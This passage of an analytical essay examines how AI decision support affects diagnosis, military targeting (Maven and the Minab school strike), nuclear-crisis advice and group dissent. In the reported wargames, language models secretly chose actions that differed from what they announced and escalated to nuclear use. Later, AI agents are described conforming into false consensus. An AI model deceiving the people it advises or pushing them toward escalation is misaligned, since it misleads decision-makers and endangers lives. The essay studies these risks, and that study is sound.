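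Software can also list several possible diagnoses instead of one. Janhonen and colleagues cite researchers who recommended this after finding that wrong automated readings of heart traces made doctors less accurate. A list lets the doctor compare diagnoses, but it can't help if the right one is missing. In the US, however, the FDA's 2026 guidance relaxed its treatment of software that gives a single recommendation.

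No trial has compared all these designs on the same cases. Only the design in which doctors record a judgement before seeing the machine's advice gives a hospital system a record of what they thought without it. The hospital can compare these first answers with the final ones to see how often advice changed a correct diagnosis to a wrong one. It can also see whether its doctors' first answers are getting worse over the years.

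### From one doctor to many hospitals

Most diagnostic errors harm one patient, and the next patient has a different illness. Early closure becomes a systemic problem when the same flaw in the advice affects similar patients in many places and the people who should catch the error have seen the same advice. A faulty update might make scanning software miss one type of tumour everywhere it is used. A new infection might look so much like ordinary pneumonia that the software calls it pneumonia in every hospital, and every doctor stops looking for other causes.

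Second opinions can lose their value in this way even if each doctor remains fairly good. In the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, very experienced radiologists rated 17.7% of mammograms wrongly when the suggestion was right and 54.5% when it was wrong. If two of them read each image and erred independently given the advice, both would be wrong 3.1% of the time after a right suggestion and 29.7% after a wrong one. A wrong suggestion therefore makes each reader about three times as likely to err, but makes it more than nine times as likely that both will.

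Anchoring can make each expert more accurate on average while making the group's average judgement less accurate. Suppose 100 pathologists judge the same slide, and that their errors and the AI's error are independent, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If each pathologist gives the AI's advice a weight of 0.3, the typical error of a single pathologist falls from 10 points to 7.6, but the typical error of their average rises from 1 point to about 3.1, because they now share part of the AI's mistake. Researchers who scored the pathologists one at a time would see only the improvement.

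MASAI measured averages of this kind. It can show roughly how many women had a missed cancer with and without AI, but not whether different hospitals would miss the same type of tumour if the software failed on it. To find out, researchers would have to randomise hospitals, not patients or single doctors, into three groups. One would work without AI, another would see a shared model's advice at once, and the third would see the same advice only after a doctor had recorded a diagnosis. The researchers would mix the same past cases into every hospital's normal work, including some where the model's unaltered advice is wrong.

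The researchers would then count how many hospitals in each group missed each case. If a group had 30 hospitals, each with an independent 30% chance of missing a case, about nine would miss it on average, and more than 20 would miss it less than once in 100,000 cases. Results from the hospitals without AI would show which cases were hard to begin with. If more than 20 hospitals with immediate advice missed a case that only nine missed without AI, early closure would have led many hospitals to repeat one model's error. The third group's results would show whether recording a diagnosis before seeing the advice prevents this. The researchers would also count the tests doctors ordered and the alternatives they wrote down, to find out whether the doctors had stopped looking or had looked and still believed the machine.

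## Does faster military decision-making leave time to check?

In Aubreville's experiment, pathologists gave AI advice more weight when they were short of time. Military staff who choose targets are often short of time too, and they can't undo a strike. Decision support could give them more time to check by taking over the slow work of gathering information. But commanders may use the faster process to strike more targets instead, and each target may then get less attention than before.

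### From data feeds to a strike order

The US military's main software for this work is the Maven Smart System, built by the company Palantir. The Washington think tank CSIS, in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, estimates that it has roughly 80,000 users and describes how they get from raw data to a strike:

1. Maven puts satellite images, drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents on a single map. At US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, it drew on 179 data sources in 2024.
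2. Computer-vision models search the images and put a yellow box around each possible target. Analysts review these labels.
3. A user selects a target.
4. An algorithm ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could attack it, using limits such as time, distance and fuel.
5. The user picks one, orders the strike and watches the result.

Staff used to move this information by hand between eight or nine systems. Maven also contains language models, which summarise documents, look for patterns across thousands of detections and suggest courses of action. At first, Anthropic supplied all of them. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, said in 2026 that his department had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and would not be again. Until Maven uses models from more than one vendor, all the military commands that ask it for a summary depend on the same company's models.

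The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* explains that, under US doctrine, a commander decides whether to strike and must distinguish military from civilian objects. But people using the software mostly choose from the objects it has detected and ranked, so they may never consider one it missed.

Buildings and other fixed sites usually go through a slower targeting process. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that Central Command keeps a list of such targets, compiled over decades, that military lawyers can scrutinise. Reviewers check each target again 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If something seems odd, they can ask for a computer to compare old and new satellite images.

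### Where the saved time goes

CSIS quotes an assessment that 20 people can do the targeting work that took 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The assessment covered exercises that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps held in 2023 and 2024. CSIS gives no figures for how many wrong targets either team caught.

CSIS reports that Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran in 2026, ten times what had been possible before. An anonymous official at the agency that analyses US satellite images told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models make targeting another five times faster. Applied to those 1,000 targets, that would mean about 5,000 a day, but this figure is a projection from one official's estimate.

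The time available to review a target is

time per target = reviewers on duty × hours / number of targets

As an illustration, suppose 20 reviewers are on duty around the clock, which gives 480 hours of work a day:

| Targets a day | One reviewer per target | Two reviewers per target, working separately |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.8 hours | 2.4 hours |
| 1,000 | 29 minutes | 14 minutes |
| 5,000 | 6 minutes | 3 minutes |

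Six minutes may be enough to confirm that a target is a tank, but it is hardly enough to find out who now uses a building. Staff can, however, do most of the checking on fixed sites before a war. If the same 20 reviewers had 30 days to check 1,000 sites, they could spend more than 14 hours on each. A high number of strikes on the first day therefore doesn't prove that nobody had time to check, at least if the military knew the war was coming.

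Whether faster software leaves more time for checking depends on what commanders do with the time it saves. Drew Cukor, a retired Marine colonel who ran the programme that produced Maven, said that staff used to spend about 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. Suppose each target took 97 hours of collecting and 3 of analysis, and software cuts the collecting to 7 hours. Commanders could keep the number of targets the same and give each one 93 hours of analysis. Or they could take on ten times as many targets with the same staff, and each would still get only 3 hours of analysis.

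But if collecting the data takes 9 hours instead of 7, the second plan leaves only one hour for analysis, so a small overestimate of the time saved removes two thirds of the time for checking. CSIS believes that Maven can speed up targeting without loss of rigour. That is possible on these figures, but only if handling additional targets doesn't take more time than the software saves.

Reviewers also have to correct the software's mistakes. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, in which Maven identified about 60% of objects correctly, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather. At 60% accuracy, analysts would have to correct about 400 of every 1,000 labels. Maven has changed a great deal since then, so these figures don't describe its current accuracy.

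### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN mission counted 157 deaths, while Iranian state media put the number at 182, including 168 children. The school stood beside a Revolutionary Guards naval base. In March, *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* (Cohen, Bordeaux and Mezzofiore) reported that the strike was an accident, according to a preliminary military investigation. Central Command had produced the coordinates from outdated information.

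The building had once been part of the base. By 2017, walls and separate entrances divided the two, and a satellite image from 2018 showed a football pitch and playground markings. In 2019, an American intelligence analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital tool. That tool had no link to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders. The Decoder, citing a *Los Angeles Times* report, adds that staff reviewed the building several times without updating its entry.

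The database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on people typing in information. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule. In a letter to the defence secretary, the Office of Senator Kaine (2026) complained that the school was on "the lists of verified targets", so its entry may have looked more trustworthy than it was.

### Three explanations for the strike

Albergotti's sources, who include former military officials, blame people and the database. They argue that the school was probably on the old list of fixed targets, while the military mainly uses AI to find unknown or moving ones. They also think AI might have prevented the strike, because software could have noticed the new walls or found the school online. Reuters reported that a scan of Iranian business listings was enough to find it. The Washington Post (2026) also reported that the probable cause was an intelligence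 error on the target list.

Later reports about the unlinked note support this explanation, but it is incomplete because the entry had been wrong for years before anyone acted on it. Cohen gives a second account in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, reporting that databases contained warnings that intelligence about possible targets in Iran was badly out of date. Senior commanders approved the strikes anyway, which two sources attributed to "expediency" in the rush to supply targets at the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the Pentagon's platform for developing targets displayed these alerts.

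If so, software did flag the problem, and people chose to go ahead. They may have lacked time to check, or they may have judged that checking wasn't worth a delay. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Maven programme, told the *Los Angeles Times* that there is no excuse for failing to verify intelligence. He also said that targeting had withered as a career over two decades, and that he could barely find people for the jobs in 2017. A shortage of trained reviewers leaves less time to check each target, just as a larger number of targets does.

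The third account comes from an unpublished Pentagon review. Bloomberg described its findings in September 2026, citing officials involved. According to Erfan (2026), who retells Bloomberg's report in a partisan newsletter under the headline *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, investigators named outdated intelligence, staff cuts and over-reliance on AI. The headline goes further than these findings, since investigators named AI as one of several causes.

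The Pentagon had cut about 90% of the staff whose job was to protect civilians, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. None of these specialists reviewed the Minab site. Rose and Allam (2026), in *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program*, report that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth polled top commanders in 2025 and that all of them wanted to keep the civilian protection programme. By August 2026, the Pentagon was considering restoring part of it.

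The investigators reportedly found that staff used Maven to do in minutes work that once took hours, and that some expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. It did not do so for Minab. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, Palantir added a function that looks for reasons to disqualify a target and for errors that human reviewers missed.

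The second and third accounts are hard to reconcile. In one, staff saw warnings about old intelligence and ignored them, while in the other they wrongly assumed that Maven would warn them. Both could be true if the warnings appeared in one system and the people approving targets relied on another, but no published evidence shows whether this happened.

### Why more time might not have been enough

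Taken together, the reports describe several checks that could have stopped the strike:

| Check | What reportedly happened |
|---|---|
| Analyst's note in 2019 | It stayed in a tool with no link to the target database |
| Earlier reviews of the building | Nobody updated the entry |
| Warnings about out-of-date intelligence | Senior commanders bypassed them |
| Review by civilian-protection staff | Nobody did one |
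| Maven | It did not flag the old intelligence |
| Optional vetting of the intelligence | It is unclear whether anyone requested it |
| Comparison of old and new satellite images | It is unclear whether anyone requested it |

Extra time helps only if reviewers use it to consult a source that doesn't share the database's mistakes. A reviewer could have studied the outdated entry for an hour and still missed the school, but might have seen the playground within five minutes on a recent satellite image. Adding a second or third reviewer also helps little if they all read the same entry, because their judgements aren't independent.

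The database also connects this strike to other targets, because any command that plans from it can repeat its errors. The Decoder reports that some American target data for Syria in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old. Suppose one target in 200 is still wrong after all checks. A force that strikes 100 targets a day then makes a mistake every other day, while one that strikes 1,000 makes five a day. If it takes a week to discover the cause, the slower force will have made three or four mistakes and the faster one 35, even though each target was checked equally well. In Perrow's terms, faster targeting couples the parts of the system more tightly.

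After the Minab strike, the military discovered the error quickly but was slow to share what it had learned. Within a week, two initial assessments indicated that the United States was responsible. As of early July, the Pentagon had not ordered the third, more thorough assessment that usually follows. A US official said a separate independent investigation was meant to replace it. Cohen's sources said Central Command let only a handful of officers see the accounts that people involved in the strike had given investigators, although those accounts could have helped commanders who were still attacking Iran.

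Central Command has since tightened its procedures and now uses more AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. This could be a real second check if the software compares each entry with recent images or public maps. If it only rereads the linked databases, it will probably confirm their mistakes. The office that oversees the military's AI was also understaffed, with only three of its ten posts filled by February 2026, the month of the strike, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026).

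### What remains unknown about Maven's role

Published accounts disagree on whether Maven proposed the school as a target. *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026) cites Bloomberg for the claim that Maven recommended the site. Albergotti's sources think the site came from the old target list. Maven may have taken it from that list and raised its priority, in which case both accounts would be partly right. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials who said the Pentagon used Maven to identify top-priority targets, but their claim is about the whole campaign, not the school specifically.

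It is also unclear whether a language model handled any information about the school, how long anyone looked at the entry, or what appeared on their screen. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October 2026 that he believed a human had made the final decision. Even if he is right, that person may have examined the evidence or merely approved a ranked list. The investigators submitted a first version of their report in April, but it was still unpublished in late October.

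### Advice in a nuclear crisis

Advice about how a rival government will react to a threat is harder to check than a target entry, which a reviewer can compare with a photograph. A crisis may also leave little time to check it. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, examined how language models behave in such a crisis by having them lead two rival nuclear powers in a simulation.

GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games. Each model played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself. On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. Both sides moved at the same time. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and Payne scored them on a scale that the models couldn't see. Nuclear alerts and posturing began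 at 125, use of tactical nuclear weapons at 450 and threats of strategic nuclear attack at 850. All-out nuclear war scored 1,000.

At least one side engaged in nuclear signalling in every game. Tactical nuclear use occurred in 95% of games and strategic threats in 76%. The only game without tactical use was the one in which GPT-5.2 played itself.

A side reached full nuclear war three times, but only Gemini chose it deliberately. GPT-5.2 reached it twice by accident, because the simulation occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more extreme one. In one of these games, GPT-5.2 showed restraint for most of 18 turns, then chose an "expanded nuclear campaign" (725), which it called controlled and limited. The simulation escalated this to full nuclear war.

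None of the three models ever made a concession, although eight of the available actions were concessions, ranging from minimal to complete surrender. This is a form of uniform judgement, since a government that asked all three for a second opinion might never hear the case for conceding. The models differed a good deal in other ways. Two copies of Claude reached nuclear use by the fourth turn and finished in seven, while two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without using a nuclear weapon. These games had different scenarios, so they can't show whether a crisis is safer when both sides consult the same model.

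### What the deadlines changed

Nine games had no stated deadline, and in the other twelve the models knew when the game would end. The results changed sharply:

| | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Games won by Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Games won by GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Games won by Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2's median highest action | 175 | 900 |

In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 rarely used nuclear weapons and lost every time it played against other models. When there was a deadline, it used nuclear weapons in every game. An armed force that had tested GPT-5.2 only without a deadline would have thought it was a cautious adviser.

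These numbers are small. If deadlines had no effect on GPT-5.2's chances of winning, a split in its wins at least this lopsided would occur about 6% of the time. Payne also built the deadlines into particular scenarios, such as a threat to a regime's survival, so the scenarios may explain part of the change. He thinks this unlikely, because each model behaved consistently across scenarios.

The deadlines also gave a losing side a reason to gamble, because its defeat would soon be final, but they didn't give the models less time to think. The games therefore show that advice can change when time is running out, but not that hurried checking makes advice worse. In a real crisis, an adviser could propose more extreme actions just as officials have less time to question them.

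### Panda and Reddie's criticism

Panda and Reddie, who both use wargames in their research, think people draw the wrong conclusions from wargames played by language models. They argue in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) that a wargame is a way of studying human judgement under pressure. Researchers learn from how players argue, which intelligence they discount and what they say afterwards. A game between language models has no human players, so it provides data about the models but very little about how a war between human leaders would unfold.

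Panda and Reddie also aren't surprised that the models escalate. The classic books on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and much less has been published on how to end a nuclear war or accept defeat. In public, governments exaggerate how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on being believed. Officials usually express their doubts in private. A model trained on published text would therefore learn mostly from the threats. If this is right, models from different companies would share the bias toward escalation because they learned from the same books. Panda and Reddie admit they can't be certain how models weigh these sources.

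This criticism is strong against using the games to predict what presidents will do. It is weaker against using them to judge a model as a possible adviser, since anyone who plans to ask a model for advice needs to know how models behave. Payne accepts that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions. His games don't include an official who reads the advice and can reject it.

A 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues did compare language models with people, giving both the models and 214 national security experts an imagined crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne's summary, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the scenario was framed. Those models are long out of date, so the result is now mainly of historical interest. The experts also played without the models' advice, so the study doesn't show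 whether that advice would have made them more aggressive or whether they would have dismissed it.

Panda and Reddie see better uses for language models in games with human players. A model could write scenarios, help players think through an adversary's likely responses, and search hundreds of pages of notes for moments when people's reasons didn't match their decisions. Help with thinking through an adversary's responses would also be useful in a real crisis, if officials had time for it.

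### Records and exercises that could settle the question

For Minab, the most useful evidence would be Maven's own records. Investigators would need to know where the target entry came from, whether the software ranked or recommended it, which warnings appeared, and when each person opened and approved the entry. If reviewers spent half an hour with the old entry and never saw the analyst's note, the database would be the main problem. If they approved the site within seconds, or closed a warning without reading the file, haste or trust in the software would be a better explanation. Records for the other targets struck that day would show whether Minab was unusual.

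An exercise could test the effect of speed. Researchers would plant outdated entries in a fictional target list, such as a barracks that has become a clinic, and randomly give reviewers 30 or five minutes per target. Half of each group would see only the database, while the other half would also get recent satellite images. If lack of time is the main problem, extra time should help reviewers catch many more errors with or without the images. If the shared database is the main problem, extra time should help mostly those who have the images. If reviewers catch 80% of planted errors when they have time and 60% when they don't, about 80 planted errors in each condition would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. More would be needed if reviewers tend to miss the same errors.

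The same exercise should include groups with and without Maven's recommendations, and some teams should decide for themselves how many targets to approve. Their choices would show whether people with faster software use the time it saves to check targets or to approve more of them.

Researchers could test crisis advice by giving human teams the same scenario and randomly choosing which teams receive a model's advice. They should separately vary how soon the crisis ends and how many minutes teams have for each decision. Each team would write down its preferred action before seeing any advice. If advice is dangerous mainly because people are rushed, teams should move towards the model's more extreme proposals only when they have few minutes to decide. If the danger is how the model itself responds to the scenario's deadline, teams with plenty of time for each decision should escalate too.

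## Do decision tools silence dissent or give it a voice?

The analyst who noticed in 2019 that the building in Minab had changed wrote a note, but it never reached the commanders. Other objections are never raised because people accept the software's answer or keep their doubts to themselves. Some researchers fear that decision support causes more objections to be lost in these ways. Others hope that software can draw out what the quiet members of a group know, or supply arguments against a plan when nobody in the group dares to object.

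### Three ways to lose an objection

Suppose a bank's software recommends a loan to a company that is about to lose its largest customer, and one member of the credit committee has heard the news. The committee can lose her dissent in three ways:

- She never forms a different view. She reads the recommendation first, assumes that it already takes the customer into account, and thinks no more about it.
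- She disagrees but says nothing, because her colleagues have already accepted the recommendation.
- She objects and the committee approves the loan anyway, because the software has a good record and she has only a rumour.

*A normative theory of luck* describes two reasons why people suppress their own beliefs when they see what others have chosen. They may think the others know more, or they may feel uncomfortable standing out. A recommendation from decision software can strengthen both. The software has processed more files than a user who disagrees with it, and once her colleagues accept its recommendation, she is in a minority.

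Blame is another reason to keep quiet. If she follows the software and the loan fails, she can say that everyone relied on it. If she overrides it and the bank turns away a good borrower, the mistake is hers alone. Let B be what a wrong override costs her, b what it costs her to follow wrong advice, and p how likely she thinks it is that the software is wrong. Overriding is safer for her only if

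(1 − p) × B < p × b, which means p > B / (B + b)

If a bank employee cares only about avoiding blame, and would be blamed equally for wrongly overriding the software and for wrongly accepting its answer, she should object whenever she thinks it is more likely wrong than right. If a wrong override would bring her four times as much blame, she should object only when she is more than 80% sure the software is wrong. When both mistakes cost the bank the same amount, it would want her to object above 50%, so it doesn't hear her doubts when she is between 50% and 80% sure. Many people care about more than blame and would object at a lower level of confidence.

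Dissent can be lost at three stages, and the losses multiply. Suppose the software wrongly recommends a loan, and each of five committee members has a 60% chance of noticing the error, a 50% chance of then objecting, and a 40% chance of then changing the decision. Each has a 12% chance of stopping the loan, and if they act independently, the chance that at least one does is 47%. Halving any one of the three figures lowers that chance to 27%. A committee that ignores objections needs a different remedy from one that never hears any, but a bank can't tell which figure has fallen if it only counts how often its committees overrule the software.

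### What other people's answers do to a crowd

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz and colleagues (2011) asked 144 students in Zurich factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland had recorded in a year. The students could revise their estimates over five rounds. Some saw the other students' estimates or the average, and some saw neither. Seeing other people's answers narrowed the range of estimates and made the students more confident, but it didn't make the group more accurate.

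The narrowing does most harm when the crowd starts out biased. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* explains that the estimates then bunch more tightly around the wrong value, which looks like agreement. Suppose a committee's estimates of a loss range from $40 million to $90 million and average $65 million, but the loss turns out to be $100 million. If everyone moves halfway towards the average, the estimates range from $52.5 million to $77.5 million. The average is still $65 million, and the member who estimated $90 million is now further from the actual loss.

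Other experiments have found that exchanging estimates helps. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence on the wisdom of the crowd* describes the findings as conflicting and gives one explanation, which is that the effect of social influence depends on how the initial estimates are distributed.

A software recommendation also differs from the average that the Zurich students saw, because it can add information nobody in the group has. If the software estimates the loss at $95 million and everyone moves halfway towards that figure, the committee's average improves to $80 million. If the estimate is $30 million, the average falls to $47.5 million. The range of estimates halves in both cases, so the committee looks equally united whether the software has helped or misled it.

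### Groups that take advice together

In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) cite an earlier experiment in which groups over-relied on AI more often than individuals did, even though only one member of a group has to spot bad advice. They suggest that some members anchor on the recommendation while others follow the crowd or avoid an argument. If so, some objections never form and others go unvoiced.

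Software can also guide a discussion without recommending anything. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) asked 138 groups of three strangers to choose the best of three job candidates. All three members knew the same four facts about each candidate, and each member privately knew two more. Each member's information pointed to a different candidate, so the group had to pool what it knew to find the best one. In text chats, groups tend to discuss the facts that everyone already knows.

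In two thirds of the groups, a language model summarised the chat, prompted quiet members and argued for an alternative when members agreed early. It wasn't given the facts about the candidates. It wrote to each member privately in some of these groups and to everyone in the others.

| Groups | All three members chose the best candidate | Private facts shared about that candidate, out of six |
|---|---|---|
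| No language model | 15 of 46 | 1.7 |
| Private messages | 26 of 46 | 1.9 |
| Messages to the whole group | 26 of 46 | 2.3 |

Correct decisions rose from 33% to 57%, a large gain from software that did not have the correct answer. But even the most open groups shared less than half of their private facts about the best candidate. The groups that received private messages did just as well without sharing significantly more, so disclosure can't be the whole explanation.

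The scoring may account for part of the gain. A group counted as correct only if all three members chose the best candidate, and groups with the language model were much more likely to vote unanimously, whichever candidate they chose. Some may have succeeded because a third member went along with two who were right. The same pressure to agree can also make a dissenter who is right give in. An earlier trial, *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025), had groups of five pool 30 facts about three cities. According to Córdova and colleagues, help from a language model increased the information that groups shared but didn't reliably make their decisions more accurate.

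### A machine as devil's advocate

Organisations have long appointed someone to argue against the favoured plan. That person often doesn't believe the arguments, and colleagues can tell. The person may also worry about becoming unpopular. A language model has no standing in the group to lose, so Chiang and colleagues tried one in the role in 2024.

Their 350 participants, in 120 small groups, predicted whether defendants would reoffend. Each person made a prediction alone, saw one from an AI called RiskComp, discussed the case with their group and then voted. The researchers had trained RiskComp on data that excluded Black defendants with few earlier offences. In the experiment, its predictions were right for 37.5% of these defendants and 62.5% of the others. The devil's advocate, built on GPT-3.5, challenged either RiskComp's prediction or the group's majority view. It either asked three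 questions at the start of the discussion or kept replying as the discussion went on.

Of the four versions, only the one that kept challenging RiskComp made groups significantly more accurate. The gain was small and only just significant (p = 0.047), and it came mainly from the kinds of defendant in RiskComp's training data. No version significantly reduced how often groups followed RiskComp when it was wrong. The devil's advocate had RiskComp's predictions but no information about which defendants were missing from RiskComp's training data, so it couldn't tell a group when its objections mattered most.

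The groups with the best results also thought they had done worst, and they rated their teammates' information as less precise and less useful. Chiang and colleagues suspect that constant argument made people uncomfortable. A manager who judged the tool by user satisfaction would probably switch off the only version that worked.

Newer models argue much better than the obsolete GPT-3.5, but a better argument doesn't help a person who is afraid to speak. Researchers have studied that problem in more recent trials.

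### Junior staff and the machine that speaks for them

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, put one "junior" in a chat with three "seniors" who would decide whether the junior got a bonus. The instructions led seniors to prefer a safe choice and juniors a bold one. Each of the 24 groups made one decision without AI and one with it. In half the groups, the AI posted its own counterarguments to the majority view. In the other half, the junior could also send it private messages, which it reworded and posted as its own. The seniors didn't know about this channel, so they couldn't tell when an objection came from the junior.

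Lee and colleagues expected the hidden channel to make juniors feel safer. It did the opposite. These are the juniors' average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7:

| | No AI | AI's own counterarguments | AI also relays the junior's messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling safe to disagree | 4.3 | 4.1 | 3.2 |
| Feeling marginalised | 3.5 | 2.9 | 4.4 |
| Overall experience of the decision | 3.8 | 4.9 | 2.9 |

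Juniors watched the group pass over their ideas when the AI presented them. "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it," one senior said. The AI also posted only once every eight messages, so a junior's point could arrive after the discussion had moved on. One junior felt intimidated when the AI presented their opinion and nobody took it up.

The AI's own counterarguments worked better because they left the junior free to speak and made disagreement less unusual. In an earlier study, *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), a junior described relief at no longer being the only one with a different opinion. Juniors also wrote about as many messages with the AI as without it, so its objections did not appear to crowd out theirs, at least within a 20-minute discussion.

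So a machine's objection can protect a person who also objects, but can weaken the objection if the machine raises it in the person's place. The evidence is thin, since only 12 juniors tried each version. The protection also gave juniors little power, as about 80% of decisions across the experiment matched what the seniors wanted. Because the choices had no right answer, the trial can't show whether groups that listened to the junior would have decided better.

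Nobody has yet followed a real committee for a year or more after it started using an AI tool that raises objections. Staff might come to see objecting as the software's job. If they also learned to ignore the software, the committee's records would be full of objections that had no effect on its decisions.

### Whether a compromise keeps the minority's view

Software can also write a statement that a divided group agrees on. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested a Google DeepMind system called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. About five people privately write their opinions on a political question, such as whether to lower the voting age. One language model drafts many group statements, and another predicts how each person would rank them. The system uses these predictions to hold a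 simulated election among the drafts. The group then votes on the leading drafts and criticises the winner, and the system writes revised versions.

More than 5,700 people in Britain took part. They preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. To see whose opinions the statements reflected, the researchers placed each text on a scale from agreement to disagreement and calculated how much weight each side's opinions had. The minority made up 29% of a group on average. Its opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statement and 0.36 in the revised one, which moved the statement a little closer to the middle.

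On this measure, the machine doesn't silence minorities, and their criticisms have an effect. But people's own opinions shifted toward the majority more often than toward the minority. The majority grew in 29–32% of discussions and the minority in 20–26%. In one set of groups, the share of groups whose members were all on the same side rose from 23% to 39%. Groups that only read one another's opinions did not converge in this way, so the mediation seems to have caused it.

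Critics disagree about what the convergence means. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) argues that the tests can't distinguish people who reasoned their way to agreement from people who found the wording acceptable. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports the philosopher Volpe's argument that aiming for consensus may conflict with deliberation itself. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) points out that the minority's influence holds only on average, and proposes a voting rule that would guarantee it in every group. Tessler and colleagues anticipated part of this criticism, arguing that a statement can describe a disagreement people have agreed to accept, and that people may endorse it because the process was fair.

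For systemic risk, the measure has a more basic limit, which is that a single line from "agree" to "disagree" shows how far a statement leans but not which reasons it includes. If one engineer out of five opposes a launch because a seal may fail in the cold, a statement calling for "appropriate caution" could give her opposition its full weight without mentioning the seal.

### Warnings in two benefit scandals

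Official inquiries show what happens to objections over years, when careers are at stake, whereas experiments last minutes and their participants risk a small bonus at most. *Unprecedented Injustice*, the 2020 report of the Dutch parliament's inquiry into childcare benefits, found that the tax authority had wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and ordered many to repay large sums. The government resigned the month after the report was published. In 2023, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme reported on the Australian programme that calculated debts by averaging people's yearly income.

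| When | Who warned | What happened to the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014, Australia | Government lawyers advised that averaging did not fit the law | The proposal that ministers approved in 2015 left the problem out |
| Early 2017, Australia | Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, wrote to the head of her department | The scheme continued |
| 2017, Australia | Terry Carney, a tribunal member, ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt | The department did not appeal, and it kept averaging |
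| 2018, Australia | An outside law firm advised that the method was unlawful | The department left the advice as a draft |
| March 2017, Netherlands | Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the tax authority, wrote that it had acted wrongly and should compensate parents | Managers set her memo aside, and it became public only in 2020 |
| August 2017, Netherlands | The national ombudsman called for compensation | The families waited more than two years |

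Australia stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, after the government's most senior legal adviser had also found against it. By then, lawyers had been raising the problem for five years. In both countries, people disagreed and said so clearly, often in writing, but their institutions carried on.

In the Netherlands, a self-learning model scored benefit claims for risk, and officials examined those with the highest scores. The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that the tax authority had unlawfully used nationality as one of the model's factors. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the officials did not learn why a claim had scored highly. An official who doesn't know why a claim looks suspicious has little to disagree with, so the model probably prevented some objections from forming.

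But Palmen's memo was about families whom a human fraud team had picked out because they used the same childcare agency. People were also responsible for the harsh repayments. Officials read the law as requiring parents to repay a whole year's benefit over a small error, and the highest administrative court accepted this reading until 2019. The model influenced whom officials checked, but not how much parents had to repay for a mistake.

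Robodebt's arithmetic was simple enough for any lawyer to follow, and several lawyers understood it. Automation removed the officials who used to check each file, but it can't explain why senior staff ignored legal advice. They had promised the government savings, and they could have ignored the same warnings about a manual scheme with the same promise, though it would have reached fewer people.

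These inquiries are a one-sided sample because governments hold them after disasters. When an official heeds a warning and drops a bad scheme, there is usually nothing to investigate. The cases show that institutions can ignore good objections for years, but not how often this happens or whether software makes it more common.

### Agreement among AI agents

Some organisations now have several AI agents work on the same question and treat their agreement as a check. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term false consensus for agents that agree on a wrong answer and reinforce it. The agents may start with the same mistake because they run on similar models, which often choose the same wrong answer, or they may start with different answers and conform to one another as they talk. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan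 and colleagues, 2025) lists both among six ways a group of individually safe agents can fail.

Agents conform strongly when they debate. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) reports experiments in which groups of agents that initially disagreed debated for twelve rounds. By the end, 94–99% of the groups were unanimous, compared with about 36% when agents reconsidered their answers without debating. When a group that had started with a two-to-one split became unanimous, the dissenter had adopted the majority's answer 73–83% of the time.

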